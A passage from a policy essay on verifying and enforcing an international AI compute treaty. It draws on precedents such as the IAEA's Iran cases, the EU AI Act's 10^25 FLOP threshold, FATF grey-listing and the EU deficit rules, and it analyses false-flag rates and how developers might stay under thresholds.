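Some of the delay was deliberate. The Bush administration wanted a quick finding, while Britain, France and Germany preferred to use the prospect of one as leverage. In October 2003 Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment and allow wider inspections. After that deal broke down, Iran signed another in November 2004, on condition that the Europeans would not support sending the case to the Council. The Board postponed its finding each time. ElBaradei also wanted more time for diplomacy. He had failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq and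 feared that Iran, if pressed too hard, would leave the treaty as North Korea had just done. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's representative on the Board, says ElBaradei openly opposed a finding in the weeks before the vote.

The bargaining collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president in 2005 and Iran resumed converting uranium. The Board then found Iran noncompliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. China and Russia had objected to sending the case to the Council at once, so the sponsors removed that demand from the draft. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran. Iran responded by announcing that it would stop applying the stricter inspection rules, so the Board's action on the inspectors' reports reduced their access.

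The Iranian timetable would be too slow for a training run. In 42 months, the suspect cluster in State B could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP more than 20 times, including three times before the first visit. Negotiations need not let the work continue, since Iran suspended much of its programme while it talked. But Iran's partners could see whether its centrifuges were turning. Governments bargaining with State B would need it to stop the run and let inspectors confirm the pause before talks began. Otherwise, B could prolong the talks until the model was finished.

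### June 2025 and the charge of bias

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the present Director General, for a comprehensive report on uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran. He delivered it on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that it had not cooperated properly with the investigation. On 12 June the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. At the end of the month the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

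Iranian officials accused Grossi of giving the attackers a pretext. The dates make the accusation understandable, but Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, six months before the finding. The finding can't have caused the plan, though it may have made the attack easier to justify. A few days into the war, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He had reported on concealment and past activities, and governments drew their own conclusions about the threat.

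Getting inspectors back has proved much harder than withdrawing them. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. UN sanctions on Iran returned that autumn. On 20 November the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared the September agreement over, according to the Persian text of a later agency report published by Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site. Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026. The Board found Iran noncompliant a second time in June and, on 9 September, voted 23 to 3 with eight abstentions to report Iran to the Council, the first such report in 20 years.

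Iran's mission in Vienna accused the agency of "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iranian officials also point out that the United States, which bombed the sites, was one of the resolution's four sponsors. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, a state broadcaster. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

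A year earlier, Kitsell (2025) had answered the charge against the staff on behalf of the four sponsors, praising the agency's professionalism and independence in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. Praise from the states that want a finding is weak evidence of impartiality, and the agency's own conduct is better evidence. Grossi told the Board that attacks on nuclear facilities violate international law and the Statute, although that put him at odds with the United States. In November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, his staff acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and suggested that Iran restore access gradually.

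Iran's point about cause and effect is a poor answer to the finding of June 2025, which concerned its conduct from 2019 until before the bombing, but a much better answer to the complaints of 2026. Inspectors can't safely enter a damaged enrichment plant during a war. Iran could still send written reports on its uranium, yet it has given the agency no information about its declared material and facilities, apart from the Bushehr power plant. But a government at war has a reason to hide where its uranium is, since the agency's reports go to a Board that includes one of the states bombing it.

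On 13 November the agency reported that it still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, including about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never opened to inspectors, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At the Board's meeting on 19 November the four sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran insisted that its cooperation would depend on its security.

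The danger is greater for an AI agency, because the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It allows attacks on AI hardware based on "credible evidence". Inspectors who record the location and layout of a data centre would be collecting the information an air force needs to attack it. The agency could keep exact coordinates and floor plans from council members, who need only the staff's conclusions to vote. A treaty could also forbid any use of force while inspectors have access and the case is still open. Neither rule would stop a government determined to attack, but both would give a suspect state more reason to let inspectors in.

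### The ozone secretariat and the criminal prosecutor

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives its secretariat a more routine role. By 30 September each year, each country reports its production, imports and exports of the chemicals for the previous calendar year. The secretariat, in Nairobi, compares the figures with the country's limits and may ask for an explanation if they don't match. If the country doesn't resolve the matter, normally within three months, the secretariat must include it in its report to the parties and inform a committee of ten parties. The committee recommends a response, and the full meeting of parties decides.

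The parties may also raise concerns about one another, but they have left this almost entirely to the secretariat, so no government has to risk a quarrel. A country that has missed a target usually receives a timetable for putting things right, sometimes with money to help, so it risks less by reporting honestly. Because the consequences of a breach are mild, governments also let officials raise cases that governments might resist if sanctions or air strikes could follow.

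The ozone procedure depends on countries reporting accurate figures. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Later measurements traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The secretariat could not have detected the emissions from its files, and scientists detected them only because the gas had reached their instruments.

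An AI agency could apply the ozone procedure to declared data centres. Operators would report their training runs, and agency staff would compare the reports with readings from the site. Annual reporting would be far too slow, because under the ozone calendar a breach in January might not appear in the secretariat's figures for 21 months. Monthly reports would catch a 58-day run before it ended, provided that the operator reported it accurately or the readings showed that the report was false.

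The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has more freedom to start a case. Under Article 15 of the court's founding treaty, the prosecutor may act on information from any source, including victims and campaign groups, without waiting for a referral from a state or the Security Council. To open a full investigation, the prosecutor must persuade a panel of three judges that there is a "reasonable basis" for one. If the judges refuse, the prosecutor can return with new evidence. Negotiators added the judges' review in 1998 to reassure governments that feared a politically motivated prosecutor.

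The time judges take to rule on a prosecutor's request to investigate has varied widely. They approved an investigation in Kenya in about four months. In November 2017 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American personnel. The judges refused in April 2019, and an appeals panel overruled them in March 2020. Six months later the United States imposed sanctions on Bensouda. The judges' approval gave her investigation a sounder legal basis but did not protect her from a powerful state.

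For AI, a similar panel could decide whether the secretariat's evidence justified a challenge inspection, leaving the finding to the council. It might consist of two judges and a computer scientist, who would have 48 hours to decide. In that time State B's cluster would perform about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which is over the ban in both MIRI drafts but only about 3 per cent of a 10^26 run. Unlike under the founding council proposed by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China could stop an inspection of its own territory by withholding consent. Both would probably resist the panel for that reason, but they might accept it more readily if the council could overturn the panel's approval of an inspection by a vote that excluded the suspect state.

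### What an AI secretariat could raise by itself

The If Anyone Builds It draft gives the secretariat an information division to combine the agency's monitoring data, whistleblower reports and information that governments choose to share. At a declared data centre, the division could compare a company's account of a training run with the monitoring data and spot a mismatch without help from any government. It could then ask for a challenge inspection, but the executive council would control the inspection and any finding of noncompliance.

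The division would be more useful if it could also declare that it was unable to verify a site, as the IAEA did over India and Pakistan. Suppose a week of logs is missing from the 50,000-chip cluster. The division asks the operator for them, waits 24 hours, and then tells every party that it can't account for 8.4 million chip-hours, about 12 times what a run of 10^24 FLOP would need. It can do this without knowing whether the cause is a failed disk or a banned model. The declaration gives State B a strong reason to produce the logs and gives other governments a fact they can act on.

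#### Intelligence from governments

The division could report little about undeclared sites without intelligence from governments, which share it when it suits them. By 2007 American officials had concluded that Syria was building a reactor, but they told the IAEA only in April 2008, more than seven months after Israel had destroyed it. Britain and the United States also kept the agency out of their talks with Libya. An AI agency could expect plenty of intelligence from the United States and China about each other, but much less about countries that neither government wanted to embarrass.

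Agencies can still check what they receive. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors examined them, and in March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were not authentic. The agency could do this without spies because it had experts and access to people who knew what genuine documents looked like. An AI agency could make similar checks with commercial satellite images, electricity data and chip makers' sales records. It should also record which government supplied each tip and how often that government had been right before.

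#### Money and the director-general

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The agency has some protection against nonpayment, because a member that falls far enough behind loses its vote. One Board member could not vote on Iran in September for this reason, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. This penalty would be weaker in an AI agency that depended on two countries. Either could halt inspections by withholding its share, and losing its vote would hardly matter to it because the agency could not hold a vote without that country.

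A reserve covering a year's costs would give the staff time to finish a case. A levy on advanced chips could also fund the agency. A 0.5 per cent charge on State B's roughly $1.6 billion cluster would raise $8 million, enough for eight inspections at the $1 million each assumed earlier. The agency's income would grow with the industry it had to monitor. But the agency would then benefit financially from more chip sales, and governments would still have to collect the levy and pass it on.

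The director-general's job security matters as much as the budget. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons agency, partway through his second term. After he had left, an international tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. Washington also opposed a third term for ElBaradei in 2005, while he was handling the Iranian case, but gave up for lack of support. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the executive council recall the director-general. A safer treaty would give the director-general a single long, nonrenewable term and allow early removal only for misconduct, by a large majority of all parties.

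#### Inspectors and their former employers

Governments may also influence an agency through the people they lend to it. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Iraq had been making that accusation for years, and the reports made it hard to dismiss Iraq's other claims about the inspectors. The commission's successor employed its inspectors directly as UN staff. An AI agency should also hire its inspectors directly, even when a government's AI institute offers experts for free.

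Staff ties to companies are a less familiar problem. Many people who can recognise a disguised training run have worked for a leading developer, so some will still hold its shares. An analyst with $2 million in a former employer's stock would gain $100,000 if a case against a competitor raised the price by 5 per cent. Even if she were fair, State B would have good grounds to object to her. The agency should require staff to sell such holdings before they start, and keep anyone who can't sell, perhaps because the company isn't yet listed, off cases involving its competitors.

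Future employers could matter even more than past ones. The chemical weapons agency normally limits its staff to seven years' service, which keeps skills current and prevents officials from becoming too attached to their posts. At an AI agency, the same limit would send every analyst back to a job market dominated by the companies they had been inspecting. Longer careers would reduce the temptation to favor those companies, but staff knowledge would go out of date quickly. A mix of long and short terms seems most workable. The engineers and accountants who count chips, read power meters and audit sales records could stay for decades and need never have worked for a developer. The few specialists who judge what a training run was for could serve shorter terms, with a paid break before they joined any company whose sites they had inspected.

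## Thresholds that open a case automatically

An automatic threshold would make an analyst's shares in a competitor matter less, because she would not decide whether a case opened. The trigger may be a quantity over a limit, a duty that a state has missed, or a bad score across many criteria. Institutions outside arms control have tried all three.

### A quantity over a limit

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as assessing dangers and reporting serious incidents.

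The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the notification rules as amended to July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself once it finds out.

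The European rule allows training above 10^25 FLOP, but failing to notify or to meet the duties that follow is a breach. It therefore resembles the 10^22 reporting limit in the MIRI drafts more than their ban at 10^24. The European right of reply would suit a treaty, because a state could explain an odd reading before anyone made a finding of noncompliance.

The research organisation Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on their developers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Such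 requests come before any formal proceeding, so the threshold's first visible effect was that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

The 50,000-chip cluster in State B would reach 10^25 FLOP in just under six days. If it kept running until the notification deadline two weeks later, it would reach 3.4×10^25. An external study for the Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) proposes that developers notify when they commit resources to the main training run, and that regulators clarify how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. The earlier date is better for a treaty because a company has to reserve thousands of chips before it can use them.

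### A missed duty

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a committee of 12 experts that promotes compliance. Under rules that governments agreed in 2018, the committee must take up a case when a country has not submitted a climate plan, a mandatory report on its emissions or a required statement about climate finance, or has not taken part in the joint review of its progress. No other government has to complain. For less clear-cut problems, such as persistent inconsistencies in a report, the committee needs the consent of the government concerned to take up the case.

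The committee took up only a handful of cases in its first few years. Its workload grew when the first of a new series of emissions reports came due on 31 December 2024 and fewer than half of the parties filed on time. (The least developed countries and small island states may file when they choose.) The committee can talk to a late government, help it find money or expertise, recommend a plan for catching up, or state publicly that the report is missing, but it can't impose a penalty. More reports arrived over the following year, but governments often file late without prompting, so it is hard to say how much the committee achieved.

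The committee is not allowed to consider the content of what a government submits, so a country avoids a case by filing a weak plan on time but may face one if it files an ambitious plan late.

An AI treaty could apply the same design to a missing declaration, a missing monthly compute report, or a refusal to admit inspectors within the 24 hours set in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The agency would know about each failure from its own files, without sensors or intelligence gathering. Mondaq reports that the AI Office did something similar in August, when it wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined its informal compliance talks.

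A missed deadline is itself a breach, so the agency could quickly find that the state failed to report or give access. Small governments also miss deadlines because they lack staff, so a treaty should allow perhaps 30 days to correct late paperwork, but only hours to give access. A state that cheats could avoid this trigger by filing on time. State B, for example, could send a monthly report showing no violations at its declared data centres while running the undeclared one.

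### A score across many criteria

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries rate each country's laws against 40 recommendations, and its actual results against 11 outcomes. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country entered a special review if it met any of several numerical criteria, including these:

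- at least 20 of the 40 recommendations rated non-compliant or partially compliant;
- three or more of six core recommendations with those ratings;
- at least nine of the 11 outcomes rated low or moderate, with two or more of them low;
- six or more outcomes rated low.

The country then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to name it publicly. South Africa's report, published in October 2021, found shortcomings in compliance with exactly 20 recommendations and rated all 11 outcomes low or moderate. The FATF put the country on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the government completed an agreed set of reforms.

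From the 2000s to 2024, the FATF reviewed more than 130 countries, publicly named about 110 of them, and took more than 80 off its lists after they made reforms. No treaty obliges anyone to punish a country on the grey list, but banks treat customers from that country as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

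This is by far the strongest record of the three, but the numerical thresholds determine only which countries enter the review. Member governments discuss the ratings before they become final, and a single rating can push a country over the threshold, so a country just over it has a strong reason to dispute one. Members also decide by consensus which countries to list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but by late 2025 it had not listed Russia, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

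An AI treaty could give each state a score that combines chip imports that don't match declared data centres, late reports, unexplained electricity use and refused visits. A state would find it harder to evade several measures than one. But an accused state would have trouble rebutting a score, because none of the items in it has to be a breach on its own. The FATF's evaluations took years, so a score seems better suited to deciding which countries get routine inspections more often than to catching a particular training run.

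### How often a flag would be wrong

Sensors inside data centres could supply readings for an automatic trigger, but some readings would be misleading. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 clusters, 10 of which break the treaty's rules. Its test detects 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The agency would then flag nine noncompliant clusters and about 50 compliant ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

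The table adds a second test with the same error rates.

| What counts as a flag | Cheats flagged, of 10 | Honest clusters flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| Either of two independent tests | 9.9 | About 97 | 9% |
| Both of two independent tests | 8.1 | About 2.5 | 77% |
| Both tests, when the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | About 25 | 25% |

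A flag that is right 15 per cent of the time justifies questioning the operator. If the agency inspected all 59 flagged sites, at the $1 million per inspection assumed earlier, it would spend about $6.5 million for every cheat it found. If it first asked for records and ran a second test remotely, inspectors would visit about 11 sites and find eight cheats. The agency should keep the first flags confidential, because publishing them would harm around 50 innocent operators.

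A 77 per cent chance that a state is cheating is too low for a referral to the Security Council, because nearly one in four of the states referred would have done nothing wrong. A third independent test, such as inspectors counting chips and checking logs on site, would raise the figure to about 98 per cent. But each extra requirement lets some cheats through, and with three tests the agency would catch only about seven of the ten. This is a reason to use the tests in sequence, opening an inquiry on one flag and requiring more flags before each more serious step.

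These figures depend on the tests failing for different reasons. A power meter and a satellite measuring waste heat would both flag a busy customer-service cluster as a training run, because they measure nearly the same thing. In the table's last row, half of the first test's false alarms also occur in the second, and only a quarter of double flags are correct. If the tests shared every error, the second would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 15 per cent. Misses can overlap too, for instance if both tests rely on logs that the operator has falsified. A chip count and an interview with an engineer are much less likely to be wrong at the same time.

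The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only one cluster in 1,000 cheated, a single flag would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, and a double flag about 24 per cent. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of cheating when a treaty deters cheating well. If the agency ran the test every month and the errors were independent, an honest cluster would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a year, and operators would soon treat flags as routine.

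Capability tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A treaty that convened states whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, as the Finnish-Norwegian call seems to suggest, would therefore be likely to cause many false alarms.

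### Why the number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high, depending on its purpose. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is supposed to single out the most advanced models. As developers spend more on training, it catches more models each year, including ones no longer near the frontier, so it has to rise to keep serving that purpose. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Raising it to 10^26 would help only briefly. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

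A treaty meant to keep models below a dangerous level would have to lower its computation limit over time, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. One widely used estimate, published in 2024, is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the treaty's signature would produce roughly what 8×10^24 FLOP produced at the start. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to fall to about 1.3×10^23 to hold capability constant.

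OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, does better on most standard tests than GPT-4, from 2023. It took about half the European threshold to train, while GPT-4 took around 2×10^25 operations by outside estimates. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable, potentially much more, before any agreement took effect, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. That research can't be metered, so an automatic trigger could enforce only the limit on training compute. Enforcing the research restrictions would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

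Training across several sites weakens thresholds that apply to one building at a time. A hundred clusters of 16 H100 chips, each small enough to stay undeclared under the If Anyone Builds It draft, would cost about $50 million. At the working speed assumed for State B's chips, they would together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. Ordinary internet connections would slow them considerably, but the technique is improving. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by further training an existing model on computers around the world. The run was small and used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. Separate machines can generate the attempts without exchanging much data.

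The third change is a shift in computation from the main training run to later stages, including use. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on the main training run. Outside analysts think GPT-5, released the next month, took less training computation than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. Models of this kind also reason at length before they answer, so more computation during use can produce a better answer. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count computation after the main training run or during use.

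Counting all computation would make the threshold useless for a data centre that serves millions of customers, but counting only the main training run would leave out much of the work. The hardest cases are those that could count as either serving customers or training. If State B's cluster spends a month answering questions and its operator then trains its next model on the answers, the month was arguably training. Only the operator knows how the answers were used, and it may not decide how to use them until the month is over.

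Before anyone had enforced the European threshold, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to it.

### Staying just under the line

When a threshold is published, companies and governments know exactly where to stop. French companies cluster at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50. Nvidia did something similar with AI chips after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with that speed cut to 400. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The United States rewrote the rule a year later to cover both chips, but Chinese companies had already bought large numbers of them.

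A developer could stay under a training limit in several ways:

- It could stop at 9.9×10^23 FLOP and continue later under another project's name.
- It could start from an existing model, which is why the If Anyone Builds It draft has a lower limit for further training. The EU's guidance treats a company that modifies another's model as a new developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original computation, which sets up another line to stay under.
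- It could exploit the unit of counting. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a treaty that did not fix the format would leave a twofold gap.

A limit on cluster speed also has gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10^20 operations a second as a figure that regulatory proposals cite for clusters. State B's cluster is rated at half that speed, so it would never set off a trigger at that level, yet it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

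Outsiders would struggle to tell a training run just under the limit from one just over it. Where developers publish enough, Epoch AI works out training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For other models, it estimates compute from benchmark performance. That method is least reliable for unusually efficient developers, who might appear to have broken the limit when they hadn't.

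The MIRI drafts partly address this by setting the reporting limit at 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times below the ban. A company that planned to stop just short of 10^24 FLOP would be monitored for 99 per cent of the run. To avoid that, it would also have to evade the lower limit, and hiding a whole run is harder than misreporting its last few hours. An agency could randomly check runs declared at just under 10^22 FLOP and count related runs by one company as a single run. Counting them together would reintroduce judgement, because someone would have to decide which runs are related.

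### Who chooses the number

Proposed training compute thresholds for international regulation differ by a factor of 10,000. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues admit that this uncertainty applies to their own limits. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much risk a government will accept.

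The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. It says it can also add further thresholds. This procedure is fairly quick, but it has still drawn political pressure. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, on scientific grounds, along with a way to rebut the presumption.

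Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, and tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

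Miotti and Wasil would have treaty members review the compute threshold at least once a year in Geneva. Compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising as often as every couple of months. Few treaty bodies could negotiate at that pace. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the experts revising the threshold lower it whenever a model matches the previous best performance on a broad set of tests with less computation. The experts would keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

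A treaty could instead schedule cuts to the limit, based on expected progress in algorithms. If the limit fell by half every eight months unless members voted to stop it, delay would make it stricter, and a state that wanted a looser limit would have to argue for it openly. But the schedule would rest on a forecast, and if progress slowed, the limit would eventually ban harmless research.

### The deficits that France and Germany got away with

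Supporters of automatic thresholds often hope they will take politics out of enforcement. The EU has tested that hope on its members' budgets since the 1990s. Euro countries are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission checks the figures, and finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide what happens to a country that exceeds the limit. Germany had wanted fines to follow automatically, but other governments insisted that ministers keep the decision.

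The 3 per cent figure had little science behind it. Guy Abeille, then an official in the French finance ministry, later said that he and a colleague came up with it in 1981, when President Mitterrand's government wanted a simple rule to restrain its own ministers.

Governments adjusted their accounts to meet the EU's deficit limit. France took over France Télécom's pension obligations in return for a one-off payment of 37.5 billion francs. Counting that payment cut its reported deficit for 1997, the year whose figures decided who could join the euro, by nearly half a percentage point of GDP. Greece reported false figures for years. In October 2009 a new Greek government said that year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP, more than three times the earlier forecast.

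Germany and France both went over the deficit limit in 2002, and the trigger worked as intended. The Commission opened proceedings, and in 2003 the Council formally found that each country had an excessive deficit and set a deadline for correcting it. Neither country did enough, and in November the Commission asked the Council to move both cases to the last stage before sanctions.

When the ministers met on 25 November 2003, Germany and France could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The Commission's proposals failed to get the required majority, and ministers instead agreed to suspend the proceedings, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the rules did not provide for it. But the court accepted that the Council had been free not to adopt the Commission's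 proposals. Governments loosened the rules in 2005, and neither country ever paid a fine.

The threshold did have some effect in this episode. Without it, few governments would have chosen to open a case against the euro area's two largest economies, and once the case was open, ministers had to protect them in public. However, an automatic opening settles only the first step. An AI threshold could put the United States or China formally under suspicion without either having to accuse the other, but the case would still go to a council on which both sat.

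After the euro crisis began, the EU tried to automate a later step. Under a reform that took effect in December 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends stands unless a large majority of euro-area ministers votes against it within ten days. With this blocking rule, two big countries could no longer escape a fine by denying the Commission a majority.

The first serious test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not acted effectively on their deficits. That finding obliged the Commission to recommend a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers agreed. Two months earlier its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said the Commission had given France extra time to meet the limit "because it is France". The reform had moved the political decision from the ministers to the officials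 who prepared the recommendation.

The EU has found it easier to punish countries for false figures than for large deficits. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported its health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over the province of Salzburg's accounts. Both fines were small, and neither required judging a country's economic policy. In an AI treaty, falsified compute reports may be easier to penalise than the training runs they conceal.

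## Reports from developers and whistleblowers

A treaty body can penalise a false compute report only if somebody can show that it is false, and the people best placed to do that usually work for the company that filed it. The treaty body can either take their information while remaining free to ignore it, or give them a right to open a case that it must examine. The Iranian opposition group that exposed Natanz in 2002 could give the IAEA information but had no right to open a case.

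### Where citizens and unions can open a case

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty with 47 parties, mostly in Europe, gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge them in court. *Decision I/7* (2004), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lets governments, the secretariat and members of the public bring cases to the convention's compliance committee, which has nine independent experts. The committee must consider a complaint from the public unless it is anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the convention.

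Almost all cases before the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee come from the public. In *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, its vice-chair, Clément, counted 210 public complaints by 17 October 2024, against three submissions by governments and five by the parties' governing meeting. The tally lists none from the secretariat. The secretariat came close to making one in 2004, when Turkmenistan did not answer its letter about a new law on public associations, but the committee instead pursued a complaint about the same law from a member of the public (UNECE, 2004). All nine cases that the committee had accepted against Ireland by 2022 began with the public, according to the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action* (2022).

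Members of the public started nearly all the cases summarized in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026). The few government complaints came mainly from neighbouring countries that could be harmed. Romania complained about a Ukrainian canal through the Danube delta, and Lithuania about a Belarusian nuclear plant near its border.

Accepting complaints from the public has made the Aarhus committee slow. In March 2025 it was still resolving complaints filed between 2015 and 2017, with two full-time staff to help its unpaid members, according to Bechtel's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025). Bechtel is a lawyer at ClientEarth, a campaign group that wants more money for the committee, but the filing dates are evidence of the delay regardless. The accused government has up to five months to reply, long enough for State B's cluster to reach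 10^26 FLOP twice. The committee also needs a government's consent to gather information on its territory.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, gives filing rights to a narrower group. Any union or employers' association may allege that a government is not observing a labour convention it has ratified. Delegates to the ILO's annual conference, who include workers' and employers' representatives, may file a more serious complaint, which can lead to a commission of inquiry. Worker delegates filed the complaints over forced labour in Myanmar in 1996 and over the suppression of unions in Belarus in 2003. Those cases led to the first two uses, in 2000 and 2023, of the ILO's strongest power, which lets its conference take measures to secure compliance with an inquiry's recommendations. The ILO's governing body, where governments hold half the seats,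 decides whether a complaint leads to an inquiry.

One advantage of the ILO's approach for AI is that an engineer could give her evidence to a union or professional body, which would sign the complaint and keep her name out of it.

### Incident reports that developers already owe

Developers have no right to open a treaty case, but some must now report their own accidents. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for these reports. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026.

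| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
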